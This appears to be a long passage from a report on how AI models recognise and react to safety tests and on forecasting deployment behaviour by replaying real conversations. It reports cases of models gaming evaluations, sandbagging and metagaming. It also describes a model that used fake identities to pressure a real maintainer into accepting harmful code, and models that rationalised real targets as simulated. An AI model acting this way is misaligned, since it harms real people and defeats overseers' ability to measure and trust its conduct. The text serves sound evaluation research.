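Better simulation can fix unrealistic surroundings, but it can't make a rare and alarming task look ordinary. Souly and colleagues argue that such a task need not invalidate a test. If the same task also came up in deployment, it would arouse the same suspicion there, so the test would still represent real use. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that hardly ever occur outside a test, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

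Counts of unprompted remarks can also mislead. Across the sabotage scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero, but the researchers could not see its reasoning, so we can conclude little from that score. The counts also include passing mentions, after which a model often went on to treat the situation as real. The model running the scenario could rewind the conversation when the tested model grew suspicious, so counting only the last version of each conversation gives a lower figure.

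None of the four models sabotaged the research. When UK AISI later tested the newer models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it again saw no spontaneous sabotage attempts, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. To settle that, researchers have to vary the models' recognition of the test and see whether their behaviour changes with it.

### Changing recognition directly

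Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, intervened on the activations of three openly available models. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in the activations that goes with recognising a test. They then pushed the activations along or against that direction while keeping the prompts the same, which is a bit like giving the patient a sedative while the doctor stays in the room.

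The table gives the rate of evaluation awareness measured on one set of prompts, a random sample of 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection.

| Model | Pushed away from awareness | No intervention | Pushed towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 13.0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0% | 7.1% | 19.1% |

The researchers had trained the probe on a different, artificial set of prompts, so the direction it found was not specific to those prompts. Changing the models' awareness of being tested also changed their behaviour, including how readily they complied with harmful requests and how far they conformed to stereotypes. But the effects differed between models in size and direction. Some models may refuse more when they recognise a test, while others may comply more because no real person can get hurt.

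This is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of remarks. But pushing on activations could disturb other things besides recognition, and a measured rate of 0% doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the information. The finding about direction still matters for correcting test scores, because a correction worked out on one model could make another model's score worse.

### Training can raise awareness too

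In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3. The trained models also wrote more often about being tested, which made the improvement harder to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that such remarks from o3 causally influenced how often it misbehaved. Part of the fall could therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the fall in deployment could be smaller.

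Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for the origin of the habit in an earlier stage of o3's development, when OpenAI was training it by trial and error to solve harder problems and had not yet begun safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests at this stage, so familiarity with them can't explain the rise.

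Yet the model did not behave better as its awareness rose. In many of the alignment tests, it kept taking misaligned actions at a similar high rate or took them more often. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story the model has been given. For two of the tests, they compared the model at the end of this early stage with the version OpenAI released.

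| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In each test, the two rates moved together. If models simply behaved well whenever they thought about being graded, the rates should have moved in opposite directions. In the log test, however, o3 may only have learned to leave thoughts about grading out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to distinguish this from a real improvement.

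In the underperformance test, o3 learned that scoring above a certain level would prevent its release. In this version, o3 referred to the evaluation more often as training progressed, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would prevent release. The model seems to have reasoned about the test mainly when it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In 2026 Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in its models' internal representations and found them about 26% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, against under 1% in real conversations. These figures measure only recognition, and it's not obvious what a model would do differently after recognising a coding benchmark, apart from trying harder or looking for the answers.

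### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. The institute had asked seven models to break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. It found that in ten of the 122 runs, a model had taken forbidden actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

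Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, about 21% of the 43 it made, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 21% doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 does such things in deployment, because UK AISI designed the test to measure the most that the models could do. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the model could not solve the task without going beyond its permitted scope. The institute notes that this mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some forbidden actions occurred in runs where the model had correct instructions. Even if the conditions were atypical, the runs show that the model can behave this way without anyone telling it to deceive.

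The case is also hard to classify as either a test or deployment, because the network was simulated but the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In August, UK AISI could not say to what extent the model had believed they were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the behaviour, better evidence that they were real people should have stopped it.

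### What the replays showed

Researchers can test this by returning the same model to the same moment and changing one thing, which no doctor can do with a patient. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while another model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.

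The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added evidence, and also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its conduct hardly changed, and with all 16 statements it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. These counts include preparing for an attack as well as attempting one.

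Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. Even so, the result supports the doubts that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise about questionnaires. Only asking Mythos 5 what it thought of the attack would have given a much too favourable reading.

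Anthropic's own replays seem at first to show something different. According to a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the run. The figure dropped to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

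The two sets of results are consistent if timing matters. UK AISI's replays began with the model about to take a decisive step, which makes them more like Anthropic's later starting points. Evidence about real people seems to have a large effect before the attack begins and very little once it is under way. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" is responsible. But for the early replays Anthropic rewrote the model's own reasoning, while UK AISI added facts to a summary. A model may give more weight to a concern that appears to be its own. Both groups relied on simulated environments and AI graders.

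The timing is the reverse of the pattern in Milan, where the rise in blood pressure faded during the doctor's visit, so a doctor can get a better reading by waiting a little longer. Someone testing an AI agent may have to look at the whole task, because a caution that changes behaviour at step 10 may have no effect at step 200.

### When a model says that it is in a test

In the replays, the added evidence changed Mythos 5's statements about the maintainer but not its actions. This counts against the explanation that it acted as it did in the incident because it thought it was in a simulation. Its stated belief may have been partly an excuse.

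Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the software project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although such files are common among human developers. Another was that the clocks showed 2026, which the models treated as a future date even though Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. The researchers never saw a clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion, whereas random mistakes would have supported both. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training details that could confirm it.

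This makes a model's remarks about being tested harder for evaluators to use. If they had discarded every run in which a model called its surroundings simulated, they would have discarded the incident itself. OpenAI also found such claims in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation.

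To see whether the incident was a fluke, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks it had built. The table shows how often each model tried to take the final, most serious step in an attack on an outsider, and how often its reasoning stated that its tool results were made up.

| Model | Tried to take the last step | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
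| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

These percentages are harder to compare than they look. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may take more risks than it would in deployment, so the 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could be too high. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may take fewer, so the figures for the newer Anthropic models could be too low. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but its successors mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to the later models comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

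"The model knew that it was a test" could point to either a white-coat or a masked result, depending on what the model takes the test to be. The same model may behave worse if it believes that nobody can be harmed, and better if it believes that somebody is grading its conduct.

A model can also score 0% because of practical obstacles. These were the main reason GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave in their reasoning when they did not go through with an attack. The other five models mostly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore a different kind of evidence from Opus 5.5's, and GPT-5.5's rate might rise on an easier task.

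### Does the mechanism match the clinic?

A patient's blood pressure rises involuntarily in front of a doctor, and in the Milan studies it rose in almost everyone. An AI model's response to a test can depend on what the model infers the test rewards, as o3's reasoning about evaluation did. The response can also vary in direction from one model to the next, and further training can change it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that next year's models will respond to testing as this year's do, whereas doctors can assume that the white-coat effect will be similar in next year's patients.

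Medicine has a closer match than the white-coat effect. Some patients take their tablets more faithfully in the days before an appointment, so their blood pressure in the clinic looks better controlled than it usually is. Their behaviour depends on the test and produces a masked result. They need not be trying to deceive anyone, since an approaching appointment can also remind them to take their tablets.

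The title of Abdelnabi and Salem's paper refers to another comparison, the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because someone is studying them. The name comes from experiments at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s, where workers supposedly produced more whenever researchers paid attention to them. The comparison is apt because it concerns behaviour and doesn't assume bad intent. The history is also a warning, because this plausible story spread for years without a careful comparison of how people behaved with and without observation. When economists re-examined the surviving factory data many decades later, they found much weaker evidence than the story suggests.

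Ferrara prefers a comparison with cars. A "defeat device" is a component that detects an emissions test and changes how the engine runs so that the car passes. Volkswagen's diesel software did this, and the United States authorities issued a notice of violation in 2015. In Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

- Some property of the input differs between tests and real use.
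- The system's behaviour changes with that property, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
- The change makes the system score better in the test than in deployment.

The definition covers both devices that somebody built and devices that emerged from training, so no one has to prove intent. It excludes safety filters that openly refuse suspicious requests and models that recognise a test but behave no differently. The second exclusion is useful because recognition alone often alarms people in the field.

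But the conditions are easier to meet than the name suggests. Suppose a shop's test questions are short, its customers' messages are long, and its assistant invents more policies when messages are long. Message length differs between testing and real use, the assistant's behaviour changes with it, nobody has declared this, and the assistant does better in the test than in real use. Ferrara means to exclude ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs, but the formal conditions don't clearly exclude them. Somebody still has to judge whether the system is responding to the test or only to a feature that tests happen to have. The term also suggests lawbreaking, which the evidence on most models doesn't support. The newer Anthropic models meet at most part of the description, because UK AISI had no deployment rate to compare with their test results.

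In the Volkswagen case, the laboratory emissions test was careful and repeatable, and running it again would have produced another pass. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy with the laboratory results by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

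## Previewing deployment by replaying real conversations

The West Virginia researchers could measure emissions on the road because the cars were already in use. An AI developer wants that kind of measurement before release, when the new model has no users. But the developer usually has records of conversations with the previous model, and can replay them to see how the new one would have answered.

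In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI previews deployment by replaying real conversations, a method they call Deployment Simulation. It is the pre-release measurement closest to ambulatory monitoring, because the readings come from a random sample of ordinary use rather than from situations that somebody picked or invented.

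### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and drop the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
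4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for every kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The shop could do this before it switches its refund assistant to a new model. It would take, say, 10,000 messages that customers sent to the old assistant, have the new one answer them without sending the answers to anyone, and have the grader count the answers that invent a policy. If the grader found 180, the shop would forecast a rate of 1.8%.

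Williams and colleagues write *r*(X → Y) for the rate of a behaviour when model X answers conversation openings from model Y's traffic, and *r*(X) for its rate once people are using X. The forecast uses *r*(X → Y) to estimate *r*(X). The estimate can be wrong if the replay differs from the real product, or if people use the new model differently from the old one.

The replay also covers only one reply. The old model wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation, and nobody responds to what the new model writes. This differs from ambulatory blood pressure monitoring, which takes readings during the patient's own day. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates, so OpenAI kept the simpler single-reply version.

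### The test on four releases

The main study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they reply. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including roughly 700,000 from two weeks in March that it uses to check the forecasts for GPT-5.4.

The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations, labelling only the last reply in each. For the deception categories, it could also read the model's written reasoning.

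Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two baselines. For the first, they assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For the second, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts whose results the company publishes in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany its models. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. They exist for only nine of the categories.

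The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have tuned the new forecasts to fit them.

### Predicting rises and falls

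A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Replay predicted this well, at least for large changes. The table covers three model changes and the nine categories for which both methods made predictions.

| Direction predicted correctly | Replay | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
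| All rates | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The 54% somewhat understates the difficult prompts' accuracy. Three of their six misses were for extremist content, where every model had zero failures on them, so they predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. The sample is also small. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the only release the researchers forecast blind. Replay predicted all four correctly, and the difficult prompts predicted two. Across all 20 categories, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, replay predicted 84% of large changes correctly.

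Replay can get the direction of a change right even when its rates are off, because the researchers compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the replayed rate of hateful content rose from 12.2 to 20.2 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0. The forecast was much too low, but the direction was right. Similarly, a cuff that always reads 10 mm Hg too low can still show that a drug is working.

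### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, reports a median error of 1.5 times. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast of 15 or 6.7 would be off by that much.

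Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. But some of the behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so even a method that only separated common behaviours from rare ones would get a high correlation.

The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 are more informative. All figures in this table are per 100,000 replies.

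| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
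| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. The worst failure, in the last row, was a falsely reassuring forecast for calculator hacking. This is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The replay predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, about 21 times the forecast.

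To compare the methods formally, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty. If the grader flags *K* replies out of *N* and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate *K*/*N*, and it grows quickly when the forecast is close to zero but the behaviour does occur. The next table gives the number of categories in which replay had the lower penalty, and a *p*-value for the average difference. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to replay if replay were no better than the method it is compared with.

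| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

So replay showed no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. The researchers made two corrections after seeing the outcomes, and both made replay look worse by comparison. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. Fixing a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts made those estimates more competitive with replay. The researchers say that replay's final win over them shouldn't count as confirmation, even though the p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of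 0.05.

That competing method was also fairly weak. It converted scores on difficult prompts into rates in real use by fitting a line to just three earlier models for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

The comparison with "no change" depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Replay's penalty was higher by the most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but its lower penalty on lying about tools offset a large part of the difference. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had a lower average penalty than "no change". Excluding that category would be unfair, though, because it was replay's worst result and a developer wouldn't have known in advance to ignore it.

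Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where it mattered, beating "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only three of the other nine. Choosing those 11 categories almost guarantees this result, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in each of them. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. The results on direction are better evidence for replay, because the difficult prompts had no such disadvantage.

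### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The third step looks for behaviours that no one has thought to count, and it has had one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. When the researchers later ran their automated search on a replay of GPT-5.1, the search found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

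Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and their search of the real traffic found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases. The conclusion also assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. This is weak support, and they describe the evidence as limited.

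### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, the researchers could separate the two possible sources of error. They replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, *r*(5.4 → 5.4), and compared the result with its real rate. The users and the model were the same in both, so any systematic gap had to come from the replay itself. They then compared *r*(5.4 → 5.4) with *r*(5.4 → 5.2), which differed only in which model's conversations supplied the openings.

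The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In clinical terms, the cuff caused more of the error than the choice of day. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate partly by luck.

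This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Before release, a developer can also partly check how faithful the replay is by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. The new model might still use tools in ways that expose other faults.

The researchers also looked at how much rates changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than between one release and the next. The change of model made the bigger difference only in the categories that varied most. The weekly swings could come from users' habits, but also from OpenAI's edits to a model's standing instructions, which it sometimes makes after release.

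This complicates the idea of a model's usual level, because "GPT-5.2's rate" is an average over weeks that may differ a good deal. Similarly, one day's ambulatory average may not hold a year later. Such differences also affect which conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a long period, hoping to even out seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

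### Whether the model can tell

Traditional tests are often recognizable as tests, so the researchers checked whether replays are too. They used GPT-5.2 throughout. Separate copies read complete conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Other copies searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test and for metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight).

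| Source of conversations | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

All the traditional tests, including two private OpenAI ones, fell between 98.9% and 100% on the first measure. The classifier mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It also flagged about one real conversation in 20 as a test. In many of these false alarms, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework, which does look like a test.

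Replayed conversations aroused slightly less suspicion than real ones on all three measures. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in replays without simulated tools.

Real and replayed conversations may still be distinguishable despite the similar percentages, because the classifier assessed them one at a time and a side-by-side comparison might reveal differences it missed. For ordinary chat, though, the result is about as good as one could hope for. It also supplies the deployment-like rate that the Evaluation Differential requires, but subtracting that rate from a traditional test score doesn't give the differential, because the tasks differ too.

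### Coding agents and simulated tools

A chat reply can often stand alone, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

OpenAI's answer is to have another model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the response that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

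- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical response, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not change anything

To test realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help.

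This is an impressive result for such a difficult setting, but it depends on the judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of a GPT-5.4 model, the simulated version's share fell to 42% for Sol's own replays. The simulations may have become less realistic, or the newer judge may be better at spotting them. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, which is when the new model is most likely to behave in new ways. The researchers could only use sessions for which they had the full state of the code.

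As a further check, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions, roughly within the margin of error. Comparing these rates is a more useful test than checking whether a judge can spot the simulation, because a simulation can contain small giveaways and still produce the same behaviour.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

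Only the developer has recent private conversations, so an outside auditor can't repeat any of this. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' misalignment rates in real use.

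Replaying WildChat conversations worked better than their age would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right in 63.9% of cases, modestly above chance. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the old conversations couldn't have contained that behaviour.

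Individual forecasts can still be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider set of five models, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts were worst in six categories related to tool use, where errors averaged about 37 times larger than elsewhere, though a few very large misses probably account for much of that average. Still, the weakness makes sense, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

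Outside auditors usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the deception categories in the three-model comparison rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled. Concealed uncertainty is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

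Anyone can run different companies' models on a public set of conversations, which is an advantage over private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

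That is a surprising amount of agreement between everyday chat and scenarios meant to provoke the worst behaviour. A model may show the same tendencies in everyday use as it does under pressure. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as overconfidence and made-up facts, in which case either method would reveal little about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

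### Whose conversations count

The private traffic is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and the business version of ChatGPT, as well as all traffic from Codex and from the interface other companies use to build their own products.

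The shop's refund assistant would probably run through that last interface, so the main study would contain none of its conversations. People who opt out or choose temporary chats may also have the most sensitive things to discuss. Similarly, if a patient took the monitor off for every argument and flight of stairs, the recording would give a fair average only for the rest of the day.

Even a complete record of past conversations may not match what people ask for after a release, because a new feature can change their requests and a more capable model may attract different work. Most of the tests here involve one GPT-5 model replacing another, so they show little about a release that changes how people use the product. Replay also can't estimate very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends keeping adversarial tests for rarer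 failures.

### Forecasts since June 2026

The fifth step, checking the forecast after release, distinguishes this method from an ordinary test score. OpenAI has published more forecasts since the main study but has done little to check them publicly.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included replay forecasts and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates because it had changed the replay software so much since.

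The forecast rate of harassment fell from 56 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But when OpenAI replayed conversations through both models with the new software, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the change in measurement rather than from the model. A clinic that switched to a different type of cuff before every visit would have the same difficulty telling whether a patient's pressure had fallen. One remedy would be to keep the old conversation openings and rerun the earlier forecast with the new software.

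OpenAI checked the new software by replaying GPT-5.5 on the model's own ChatGPT traffic. For harmful content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be due to chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. The check tests how faithful the replay is, but not whether it can predict the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet.

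The closest example to a confirmed forecast comes from coding agents used inside OpenAI. The company grades misaligned actions by severity, and level 3 covers those that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it found increases of "similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real use, but it doesn't give the two sets of figures side by side. Some of the replayed openings came from employees' use of an early version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's traffic.

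In August, an update replaced a model in ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In staged conversations with simulated users, the new version gave acceptable answers about self-harm 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, reports no increase in bad answers when the company tried the model online. That looks like a white-coat result, though OpenAI was still investigating the discrepancy. The card contains no replay forecast. One could have shown, before the online trial, whether the decline appeared in ordinary conversations.

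In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported another replay of coding agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 or above and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Flags for searching for login credentials, however, were more common for Astra.

This time the replay did arouse suspicion. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, OpenAI considers its side-by-side test more informative. In that test, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the mixture of models can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol, which faced the same tasks.

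When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion alone is less likely to explain its better result. However, the filter detects only suspicion that a model writes down, and the same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. The grader also relied on that reasoning, so Astra could have fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour is harder to see.

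## Monitoring a system after release

Once a system has users, its owner can measure it on their conversations instead of replaying conversations from an older model. The owner decides which interactions to draw from, samples some at random, has a grader label them, and tracks how often each label occurs over time. Each step can go wrong without obvious signs, and some of the errors closely resemble those in ambulatory blood pressure monitoring.

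### Choosing what to sample

A sampling frame is the full list of things that could end up in a sample. For the shop's refund assistant, it might be every conversation in a week, including those that customers abandoned, those in other languages and those in which the software crashed. If the frame leaves out the crashes, the measured rate doesn't cover them.

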